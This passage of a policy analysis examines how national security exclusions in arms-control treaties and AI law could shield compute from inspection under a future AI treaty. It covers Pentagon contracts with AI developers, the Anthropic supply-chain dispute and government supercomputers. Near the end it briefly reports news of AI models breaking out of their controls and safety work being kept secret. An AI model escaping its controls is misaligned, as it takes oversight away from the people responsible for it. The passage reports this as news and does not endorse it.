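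In early 1998, while Congress was still considering the bill, Amy Smithson argued in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the refusal power directly contradicted the American promise to accept challenge inspections anywhere. She predicted that other countries would use the same loophole to refuse inspections that the United States wanted. Under general treaty law, a state can't justify breaking a treaty by pointing to its own statutes, so a refusal would probably put the United States in breach, but the inspectors would still be kept out.

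Three years later Tucker called the power the most damaging of three exemptions that Congress had written for the United States. The other two ban the export of samples for analysis and sharply limit how many chemical plants the country must declare. He wrote that India and Russia had taken steps to copy the exemptions, but did not describe those steps. The prediction that other states would copy a refusal is also untested, because no government has received a request for a challenge inspection.

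Supporters of the exemptions in Congress feared that inspectors would take military and commercial secrets. Smithson answered that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the convention's own protections. The political case for the exemptions is stronger. The Clinton administration accepted them in a deal with Senate leaders to secure ratification, and its officials played down their effect. Smithson thought the convention would have suffered badly without the United States. If the United States would not have joined without the refusal power, the other members gained a participant they needed, and a president could still limit the damage by pledging never to use that power, as Tucker proposed. An AI treaty would probably face similar bargaining in the Senate.

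### Nuclear fuel for submarines

The next design allows secrecy with conditions. Under the NPT, non-nuclear states promise not to make nuclear weapons, but the treaty doesn't forbid them from using nuclear material for other military purposes, such as powering submarines. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement for those states, INFCIRC/153, covers such uses, each of which it calls a "non-proscribed military activity".

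A state that wants to use the rule has to:

- tell the IAEA about the activity, and confirm that it breaks no earlier promise to use the material only peacefully;
- promise not to use the material for nuclear explosives while safeguards are off;
- agree with the IAEA, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply;
- keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports.

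Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The state alone decides whether to build a submarine. The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only timing, procedures and reporting. It does not approve the military activity and has no right to classified information about it.

The agency therefore knows how much material is outside its normal accounts, which it would not know under an outright exclusion. It can compare the amount that left safeguards with the amount that eventually returns. In the meantime, the fuel may spend decades in a submarine at sea, and it may be uranium enriched enough for weapons. An AI agreement based on the same idea might specify how much compute a state is withholding.

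The rule dates from the early 1970s, and no state has yet used it to take material out of safeguards. Canada considered buying nuclear submarines in the late 1980s but gave up the plan in 1989. Australia and Brazil are now seeking to use the rule, and both were still negotiating with the IAEA at the start of 2026.

Australia asked to begin negotiations in 2023, after it agreed with the United States and Britain to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS partnership. It plans to receive its first boats from the United States in the early 2030s. The partners say Australia will get its reactors as sealed, welded units and will not enrich uranium, make reactor fuel or reprocess spent fuel. Removing the nuclear material would disable the submarine, and turning that material into a weapon would require plants that Australia has said it won't build. Inspectors could therefore watch the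 rest of Australia's small nuclear program for signs of such plants.

Brazil is a harder case because it enriches uranium and makes its own fuel. In 2022 it opened formal talks under an equivalent article of its agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and the two countries' joint nuclear accounting agency. That article allows "special procedures" for material in naval propulsion. The parties have to settle where in Brazil's fuel production the normal safeguards stop. If they stop too early, inspectors would be unable to see part of a fuel factory. Brazil also has no Additional Protocol, so the IAEA has fewer rights to look for undeclared work elsewhere in the country.

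China has objected to the Australian plan, arguing that the drafters of paragraph 14 did not foresee nuclear-weapon states handing over tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, and that all IAEA members should have a say in the terms. Australia and its partners answer that the paragraph calls for an arrangement between the state and the agency. Critics in the West worry less about Australia than about another government that might later cite the precedent, remove enriched uranium from safeguards for a submarine it never finishes, and use it to build a bomb.

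The paragraph leaves the details open, so the terms of the first arrangement will matter more than its text. If Australia accepts checks on the sealed units before installation and after removal, Brazil will find it harder to refuse something comparable. A looser first arrangement would make it difficult to hold the next applicant to stricter terms.

### Treaties that list their sites

The United States and the Soviet Union took another approach in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could visit only the places on an agreed list, so the treaty needed no national security exclusion to keep other sites private.

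American negotiators first wanted the right to inspect suspect sites anywhere. They backed away in 1987, when Moscow showed that it might accept, because the same right would have opened American military sites and contractors' plants to Soviet inspectors. By then both sides had also agreed to eliminate the whole class of missiles. This made cheating easier to spot, because a single sighting of a banned missile would prove a breach.

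The list worked well for the declared missiles. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, and each kept inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The inspectors at Votkinsk could measure and scan large containers as they left, without entering the factory. The right to inspect lapsed in 2001, but the ban remained in force. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, it could no longer request an inspection. The dispute was never resolved, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

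New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at listed bases and other facilities. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host kept covered. The two sides also exchanged data twice a year and promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means", the satellites and other intelligence systems used to monitor sites off the list. They carried out 328 inspections before the COVID-19 pandemic halted them in 2020.

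The inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia withdrew all its facilities from inspection under a clause in the treaty's protocol that let a party exempt facilities temporarily in exceptional cases. The clause was meant for unusual circumstances at a base. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. An AI treaty with such a clause would need to limit how many sites a state could exempt at once, and for how long.

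Negotiators decide in advance what a listed-site treaty leaves out, which gives both sides more certainty than a right to withhold that officials can invoke later. But the approach depends on finding unlisted sites by other means. Satellite images can show a missile silo or a submarine under construction, and its purpose is plain. They can also show a large data center's cooling equipment and power lines, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a military model or streaming films. An AI treaty that listed only commercial data centers would leave intelligence agencies to monitor the military ones, and chips could be moved from one kind to the other between inspections.

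### The exemptions in AI law

Existing AI instruments contain broad security exemptions. The most detailed is in the European Union's AI Act. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. It also preserves member states' powers over national security.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. Under the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act. If a military system is later used for civilian or police purposes, it comes under the Act from then on. But an army that uses a civilian product for defense is exempt for that use, even if the product had to comply when it went on sale.

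The Act's national security exclusion does not clearly cover general-purpose models. The Act regulates these models separately from the systems built on them, and the exclusion, in Article 2(3), mentions only systems. The research exemptions in the same article mention both. The natural reading is that a developer who sells a model in the EU must meet the duties for models even if an army is among the customers. Those duties include technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, risk assessment, security measures and reports of serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluations.

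In the invented data center, the Commission could therefore ask about the commercial model if the company offered it in Europe. It would have little power over the version on the secret network. It would probably have none over a new model trained in the locked hall solely for the armed forces, because the duties for models begin only when a developer puts one on the EU market. The Act would not give the Commission a count of the chips in the hall either, because it regulates products and does not require anyone to declare a data center.

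Companies and governments make the first judgment about what is exclusively military, but courts can review it. In a 2020 case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government requiring telecommunications companies to hand over data could not escape EU privacy law merely by invoking national security. The AI Act's drafters may have had that ruling in mind when they extended the exemption to every "type of entity". It is uncertain how far the court would follow the ruling in a case about the Act.

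The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention. Parties also do not have to apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

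"Related to" is broader than the EU's "exclusively", and a government could stretch it, like the American "associated with", to cover a commercial training run. The convention's explanatory report weighs against that reading, because it treats dual-use systems as covered by the convention to the extent that their developers intend them for purposes other than national security. But each party applies the exemption for itself, and the other parties see only the reports it submits to their joint conference. They have no inspectors and no court of their own to hear a dispute.

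Both instruments are too new to have been applied much. Their wording still matters for a future treaty, because European negotiators would probably start from language their governments have already accepted. The EU's version would at least keep the rules in force for a model with even one civilian customer, but neither version would help an inspector find out how many chips a state had set aside for its armed forces.

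| Design | What a state can withhold | Who decides | What stays visible | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Sensitive details inside a site; US law adds outright refusal | Host and inspectors negotiate; the US president can refuse | The site, its exits and the host's degree of cooperation | No challenge inspections since 1997 |
| Naval reactor rule | Nuclear material during military use | The state chooses the use; the IAEA agrees timing and reporting | Total quantity and composition | Australia and Brazil still negotiating at the start of 2026 |
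| INF and New START | Every site off the list | Negotiators, in advance | Listed sites, and whatever satellites can see | Hundreds of inspections; both treaties have ended |
| EU and Council of Europe AI rules | Exclusively military systems (EU); defense and security activities (Council of Europe) | Companies and governments first; courts can review in the EU | Models and systems with civilian uses | Little practice and no international inspectors |

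## Could a defense contract shield an AI developer from inspection?

If an AI treaty copied the American nuclear exclusion, a defense contract could probably shield part of an AI developer's work from inspectors. The amount shielded would depend mainly on where the company did its secret work. Most of the leading American frontier AI developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) have agreements with the Pentagon. The public records mostly describe finished models running on secret government networks. None describes secret work at the large campuses where the companies train their models, which inspectors would most want to visit.

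### From prototypes to classified networks

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to develop AI agents, models that carry out a series of steps on their own, for national security missions. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

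The Pentagon initially committed $1.9 million to OpenAI's project, far less than the ceiling, and most of the work was to take place around Washington, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. The contract database HigherGov still lists the award's potential value as just under $2 million, with an end date that has moved from June 2026 to June 2027.

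The fullest account of the four awards is The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The news site sued for the contract records and in September published findings from more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. All four companies had agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon as well as supply models. They could receive test data and briefings on military missions and threats to guide development. In return, they would brief officials on how their models performed and what later ones might do. Google also agreed to describe how adversaries use AI, in both classified and unclassified settings. These exchanges could bring military information into a developer's offices even if the developer does no classified computing there.

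In early 2026 the Pentagon moved to put the companies' models on its classified networks, and OpenAI agreed on 27 February. Its amended contract lets its engineers work inside military organizations, including the combatant commands that run operations. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it would provide its models only through a cloud and would not install them on devices in the field. It also said it would run its own "safety stack", the filters and monitoring software around the model, and involve staff with security clearances.

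Google amended its contract in April to allow classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The amendment gives the Pentagon access through an API, which lets a customer's software send queries to a model.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies: SpaceX (which had taken over xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined soon after. Some of the eight companies had active contracts, while others had agreements with contracts to follow, a Pentagon official said in Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Nvidia's agreement covered its Nemotron models, not its chips, and Reflection had not yet released a model. Amazon and Microsoft had worked in classified environments for years, and it was unclear how much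 the announcement changed for them, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026).

The May agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, according to Military Times reporter Noury. Impact Levels are the Pentagon's grades for cloud services, based on data sensitivity. Level 5 covers "controlled unclassified information", which officials restrict but do not classify. Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. The published grades end at Level 6, but officials and contractors generally use "Level 7" for Top Secret and more tightly restricted work.

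SIPRNet is the Pentagon's main network for Secret information, and JWICS carries Top Secret material. Both are air-gapped, meaning isolated from outside networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. A model that serves either network therefore has to run on machines cut off from those that serve the public.

### The removal of Anthropic

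Before these agreements, Anthropic's Claude had been one of the few models available for classified work, largely through Maven, a military data platform run by Palantir. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the negotiations collapsed. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon bar its products from military contracts.

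The courts have split over the designation. In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic under one of the laws. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked that court to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

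The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted him as saying the Maven work had moved months earlier. There appears to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon met its deadline.

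### Where the classified work runs

A classified workload (computing that uses or produces classified information) can run on the government's hardware, in a cloud company's separate data centers for classified customers, or at the AI developer's site. An exclusion would shield different buildings from inspection in each case.

Most of the known arrangements appear to use classified clouds. According to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the computing environments for the models, so the Pentagon can use existing secure clouds. OpenAI has confirmed that it uses a cloud but has not named the operator or the building. It is unclear whether the other companies accepted the same restriction on where their models run. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* presumed that they had accepted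 OpenAI's terms of use, but those terms may not determine where a model runs.

| Arrangement | What is classified | Where it runs, as far as is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype awards, July 2025 | Some briefings, and possibly some redacted deliverables | OpenAI's work mostly around Washington; location of the computing not public |
| ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform | Nothing; the platform handles unclassified information | Pentagon platform at Impact Level 5 |
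| OpenAI agreement, February 2026 | Use on classified networks | A cloud; operator and building not public |
| Google amendment, April 2026 | Classified military work through an API | Not public |
| Agreements with eight companies, May 2026 | Work at Impact Levels 6 and 7 | Pentagon networks, with cloud companies supplying computing environments |
| Claude, before its removal | Intelligence and operational work | Largely through Palantir's Maven; building not public |

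If most secret computing takes place in classified clouds, an exclusion would mainly protect buildings owned by Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle. The developer would have supplied a copy of its model's weights, but its training campus would be somewhere else.

In a memorandum of 27 October, Michael ordered a study of how the Pentagon can use commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. The study will cover the buildings and equipment that suppliers need, how they obtain security approval, and whether one approval could serve several parts of the department. If approval becomes easier, more commercial sites might take on classified work, including some sites that also train commercial models.

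### Which claims would justify an exclusion

An exclusion modeled on the nuclear one could cover activities, locations or information. The government would have the best claim for a hall or building it had approved for classified workloads. The military's use of the machines would be the activity, the hall the location, and everything on the machines the information. Private ownership would probably not matter, because the Defense Department's nuclear rules extend to spaces it has leased, funded or used. A private data center on federal land would have another link to the government.

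Even for a data hall used for classified work, a foreign government could argue that officials can keep the work secret without hiding the number of machines, much as the United States declared only part of the work at its nuclear weapons laboratories. An AI treaty could protect the work in the hall and still require a chip count. If the hall belongs to a cloud company, the national security exclusion does not protect the AI developer's own campus.

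The government would also have a good claim if a company fine-tuned a military model at an otherwise commercial site. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, specialized dataset. If that data is classified, the chips processing it need as much protection as any other secret system, and the new weights may reveal some of what the model learned. This claim would be awkward for a treaty that regulates training, because fine-tuning is a form of training.

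The Pentagon has shown interest in customized models. The 2025 contracts anticipated "iterative refinement" of the companies' models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that a later OpenAI contract document called for a version with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely turn down a military request. OpenAI replied that the document was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. According to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, the updated agreement still refers to mission-focused models, although the government redacted much of it. No public source establishes whether any classified fine-tuning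 has begun or where it takes place.

A treaty partner could answer that a company doesn't have to do classified work at a site it also uses for commercial work. The company can copy the finished model into a classified cloud and fine-tune it there. If it uses its commercial campus anyway, it has a good claim to secrecy only for the chips that handle the classified data, and only while they handle it.

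A claim based on shared weights is weaker because it depends on the broad reading of "associated with". Officials might argue that a rival could search the civilian weights for inputs that would make the military version fail, and that the exclusion should therefore cover the site where the company trained the original model.

A government could use the reasoning in the appeals court's ruling on Anthropic to link a commercial training campus to a secret network. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model, ClaudeGov, after deployment. The judges still found that Anthropic could influence the model, because the company had trained it and could in theory send updates. The case was about who may supply the Pentagon, and the judges did not consider inspections.

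Excluding the weights wouldn't require excluding the campus, however, because an inspector can count chips, and perhaps establish how long a training run lasted, without obtaining the model. Excluding the weights also makes little sense for models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which outsiders can already examine and modify. Michael's account of the move away from Claude suggests that the Pentagon can replace a developer's model within months, which makes it harder to describe the developer's campus as an inseparable part of a military system.

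Employing cleared staff is even less reason to exclude a building. OpenAI's cleared engineers may know about military operations, and a foreign inspector who interviewed them or examined their laptops might learn secrets. But managed access could deal with that risk if the company kept those employees out of interviews and stored their classified papers in an approved room. Many of the engineers may do their secret work at military sites anyway.

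If one cleared employee were enough to exclude a workplace from inspection, more workplaces would be excluded as clearances spread. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, plans to test a type of contract that speeds up clearances for startups (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*).

A contract that involves no classified work is the weakest basis for shielding a developer from inspection. More than 1.7 million people have used GenAI.mil, but its versions of ChatGPT and Grok are approved only for unclassified information, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. Selling such tools does not by itself involve a secret activity or location. If a contract alone were enough to prevent inspection, inspectors could visit Anthropic, which lost its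 military work after refusing the Pentagon's terms, but not the three rivals that won the same award in 2025.

OpenAI's 2025 award is an "other transaction", a flexible kind of agreement that the Pentagon's normal contracting rules do not automatically cover. Those rules include a clause requiring contractors to notify the Pentagon when they have to report nuclear activities. If an AI treaty relied on a similar clause, officials would have to write it into each such agreement, or they might learn late that a supplier had something to protect from inspection.

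Even the weaker claims could succeed under the American nuclear model, because the United States alone decides what to exclude. Its courts would probably be reluctant to interfere. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court in Anthropic's case asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favor because national security was at stake. A treaty partner would have to negotiate a narrower exclusion beforehand, since it could hardly count on winning a dispute later.

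### A campus with 2 percent classified work

Suppose a developer owns a campus of five buildings, each with 20,000 chips. One building has a locked hall with 2,000 chips, or 2 percent of the campus's 100,000. Cleared staff there fine-tune the company's commercial model on classified data and run the resulting model for a Secret network. A treaty requires states to declare large data centers and forbids any training run above 10²⁶ operations.

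On a narrow reading, the exclusion covers the hall. At the same rate per chip as in the earlier example, the capacity of the hall over 90 days is:

2,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The hall would need about four years to reach the treaty's limit. Inspectors could count the other 98,000 chips and check what the company had declared about them.

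On a broad reading, the exclusion covers everything associated with the classified work. The government could point out that the company trained the original model in the other four buildings, that the same engineers work across the campus, and that classified work might need more chips in a crisis. It could then exclude all 100,000 chips, which could reach the treaty's limit in about a month.

| What the exclusion covers | Chips withheld | Capacity in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
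|---|---|---|---|
| The locked hall | 2,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 4 years |
| The building that contains it | 20,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 5 months |
| The whole campus | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About 1 month |

The amount of classified work is the same in every row, but the withheld compute (AI computing capacity that a state keeps out of routine inspection on security grounds) is fifty times larger in the last row than in the first. Faster chips would shorten all the times in proportion.

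American practice partly supports both readings. The partial declarations at the nuclear weapons laboratories support the narrow one, while the Defense Department's nuclear instruction supports the broad one because it can cover another party's facility that is near a defense site or associated with one. The instruction also excludes a facility by default until officials have the essential facts. If an AI rule copied that default, the whole campus could be left out of the declaration while officials worked out which chips the secret project used.

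The possibility of a crisis is a stronger reason for excluding the whole campus than the shared engineers are. The engineers pose a real risk, but the company could manage it by keeping them away from the inspectors. A military that expects to take over commercial chips at short notice will not want a foreign inspector to know how many it can take, or to notice when it takes them. Still, permanently excluding 98,000 chips because the military might someday need some of them would leave little for inspectors to see. China could also apply the same reading to its own companies that do both civilian and military work.

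Even the narrow reading would leave a gap if the treaty were meant to limit what models can do, and not only how much computing goes into training them. Fine-tuning usually needs far less computing than training a model from scratch. The company could train a model within the limit while inspectors watched, then fine-tune it on the 2,000 hidden chips to give it dangerous abilities that nobody outside the hall would see.

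### Why a company might want classified work

The broad reading would give companies a motive to seek classified work. A developer that set aside 2 percent of its chips for a secret project would shield the other 98 percent from inspection, which could be worth more than the contract if the inspectors came from a rival country. No public evidence shows that a company has sought Pentagon work for this reason. But companies have had no foreign inspectors to avoid so far, so their past behavior is a poor guide to what they would do under a treaty.

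The Pentagon's current policies could make it easier for an AI developer to use a defense contract to avoid inspection, although officials want faster clearances and simpler approvals in order to attract more suppliers. Michael has argued that the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model.

However, officials would decide whether to invoke an exclusion, so a company could not obtain one by itself. A company that depended on officials for protection from inspectors would also find it harder to refuse their other demands. In October, 17 former national security officials warned in a court brief that the Anthropic ruling would let administrations punish companies that fell out of favor, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also argued that no company could keep its safety promises "if any safeguard DOD dislikes"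 could lead to a designation. Officials who could also withdraw a company's exclusion would have even more influence over it.

President Trump has directed federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to coordinate with it on those requests, according to a news item published alongside Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says*. The directive concerns domestic oversight, but the White House would probably want at least as much control over what contractors tell foreign inspectors.

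Developers may also prefer a reciprocal exchange to complete secrecy. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives and used to be deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary, urged caution on 2 November about AI talks with China. She advised thinking about what information Americans could "expect in return for what you are sharing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Her advice supports demanding equal access to Chinese sites as much as it supports refusing access to American ones. A company that wanted to see what its Chinese competitors were doing might accept inspections it would otherwise resist.

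### When safety work becomes secret

The government could also hide a company's safety work by classifying it. An AI treaty might require developers to report dangerous test results or serious incidents, and officials could argue that the reports would expose national secrets. They would sometimes be right, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone else do the same.

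Patrick Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on undisclosed safety measures after models had broken out of their controls. Lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", while companies proposed ideas that would keep them receiving federal contracts. This does not establish that officials had formally classified the measures or wanted to keep them from a future inspector, but it does show that safety measures and government contracts were part of the same negotiations.

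In the contract records, OpenAI's February amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The documents released so far on Google's and xAI's equivalent agreements have no such section. OpenAI says its arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the military respects the company's limits. These checks may work well, but outsiders can't assess them, so a foreign government would have to trust both OpenAI and the military.

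Under the 2025 contracts, all four companies also predict for the Pentagon what risks their future models will pose. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. Secrecy would make the problem worse, because outside experts could not check the predictions against what happened later.

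How much information about new AI models becomes secret could depend on which agency tests them. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up voluntary testing run by the National Security Agency, which gathers intelligence and protects classified networks. OpenAI supports federal testing and has suggested that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could run it. An intelligence agency would probably classify more of its methods and results than a civilian center would, though either might have good reason to keep details of a dangerous capability from the public.

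Safety tests use few chips compared with a large training run, so keeping them secret would hardly affect inspectors' count of compute. However, the secrecy would deprive inspectors of evidence about what a model can do and whether it has escaped control. Without that evidence, a treaty that only capped training runs could still work, but one that set rules for dangerous capabilities would be much harder to verify.

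Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, US officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had someone produce it. Officials normally can't classify a developer's own tests of a commercial model, so the developer could report them to an inspector. If the company runs the same tests under a Pentagon contract, the government may be able to classify the results, even if the staff did all the work on ordinary computers in an ordinary office.

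## How would government supercomputers be declared?

The US Energy Department runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, and several of them simulate nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would have to deal with these machines because their chips can also train AI models. The department, its laboratories and their suppliers have already published the location, maker and purpose of most of the large machines, and often the number of chips. Declaring those facts to a foreign government would therefore reveal little about weapons.

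### The machines in late 2026

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for warheads, oversees three weapons laboratories: Lawrence Livermore in California, and Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico. The department's other laboratories, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne in Illinois, mainly serve open science.

Livermore's El Capitan came second in the June 2026 edition of the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers by their speed on a standard test. It reached 1.809 exaflops, or 1.809 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). TOP500 (2026) announced that the top ten did not change in November. El Capitan cost $600 million and handles classified work on the nuclear stockpile, while a smaller related machine, Tuolumne, does unclassified work in the same data center, according to Axios' *Up close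 with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). Less prominent NNSA machines also attract publicity. A networking company announced the deployment of Lynx, another Livermore cluster, according to Chen's *Cornelis-powered Lynx supercomputer enters service at LLNL, expanding NNSA computing capacity* (2026).

Los Alamos uses its Crossroads supercomputer to predict how weapons behave and plans to replace it with Mission, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The manufacturer, HPE, describes Mission as a national security machine and its companion, Vision, as a machine for unclassified research. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) gives 2027 and 2028 as the dates for their full deployment but doesn't give chip counts. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) expected Starlight, the first part of Mission, to arrive before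 the end of 2026. Starlight consists of two racks of a model that holds 72 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual chips for AI). Mission will also have 2,300 standalone general-purpose processors, according to NVIDIA.

Sandia keeps its supercomputers in a plain building on Kirtland Air Force Base. The machines simulate how hypersonic nuclear weapons would move through the atmosphere and what would happen if one warhead detonated near another, according to Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers*.

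Oak Ridge and Argonne are both open science laboratories. Oak Ridge has Frontier and Argonne has Aurora, which ranked third and fourth in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Oak Ridge has also opened Lux, the first new machine for the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI tools for research. A larger Oak Ridge machine, Discovery, will arrive in 2028 through ordinary government procurement, according to MeriTalk. Argonne is working with Nvidia and Oracle on two AI machines, Solstice and Equinox, which Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* describes as "still in early stages of development".

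| Machine | Laboratory | Main use | AI-capable chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | Classified weapons work | 46,080 or 44,544 (AMD) | Running |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Weapons program | 144 in its first part; no total in the department's announcement | Full deployment due 2027–28 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Unclassified research | None in the department's announcement | Full deployment due 2027–28 |
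| Frontier | Oak Ridge | Open science | About 38,000 (AMD) | Running |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | Genesis Mission and paying customers | More than 4,000 (AMD) | Running |
| Aurora | Argonne | Open science | About 64,000 (Intel) | Running |
| Equinox | Argonne | Genesis Mission | About 10,000 planned (Nvidia) | In development |
| Solstice | Argonne | Genesis Mission | 100,000 planned (Nvidia) | In development |

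Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has published two chip counts for its El Capitan supercomputer. The laboratory's *El Capitan* lists 46,080 chips, four in each of 11,520 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine). Its *Reference Systems* also lists 11,520 nodes, but only 44,544 chips. The gap of 1,536 chips, about 3 percent, may have an innocent explanation, such as spare nodes or an out-of-date page. But if an inspector had been given the lower figure and counted the higher one, the United States would appear to be hiding chips. A treaty would need to specify whether a declaration covers every installed chip or only those that users can access.

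Outsiders' estimates can be much less accurate. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, estimated that Lux and Equinox each had about 10,000 GPUs, but Lux turned out to have fewer than half that many. Outsiders do better when they know a machine's speed. AMD and HPE gave no chip count for Lux, so TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) divided the machine's rated speed by the speed of one chip and got roughly 4,030. If a government publishes a machine's speed and type of chip, outsiders can therefore work out roughly how many chips it has.

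Some of the computing for the Genesis Mission may take place outside government buildings. Companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. If a developer lets government scientists use a model in its own data center, the chips belong in the declaration for that data center. Adding them to the laboratories' figures as well would count them twice.

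### Why El Capitan is hard to classify

El Capitan's hardware stayed the same when it moved from open to classified work. The technology site ServeTheHome photographed the machine just before the classified work began. If a treaty had excluded machines based on their current use, about 45,000 chips would have dropped out of the American declaration on the day of the switch, and an inspector who had counted them the week before would have had no right to return.

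The same machine can also run both weapons simulations and AI. When El Capitan opened, Pat Falcone, Livermore's deputy director for science and technology, said generative AI was creating new possibilities for the laboratory, according to Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025). Scientists use AI on El Capitan for fusion research, while Tuolumne's unclassified work includes climate models and drug discovery, according to Digital Engineering's *AMD Powers Fast Supercomputer, El Capitan*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) expects Mission to help manage the stockpile with both simulation and AI. A treaty therefore couldn't divide these machines into "weapons" and "AI" and count only the AI ones.

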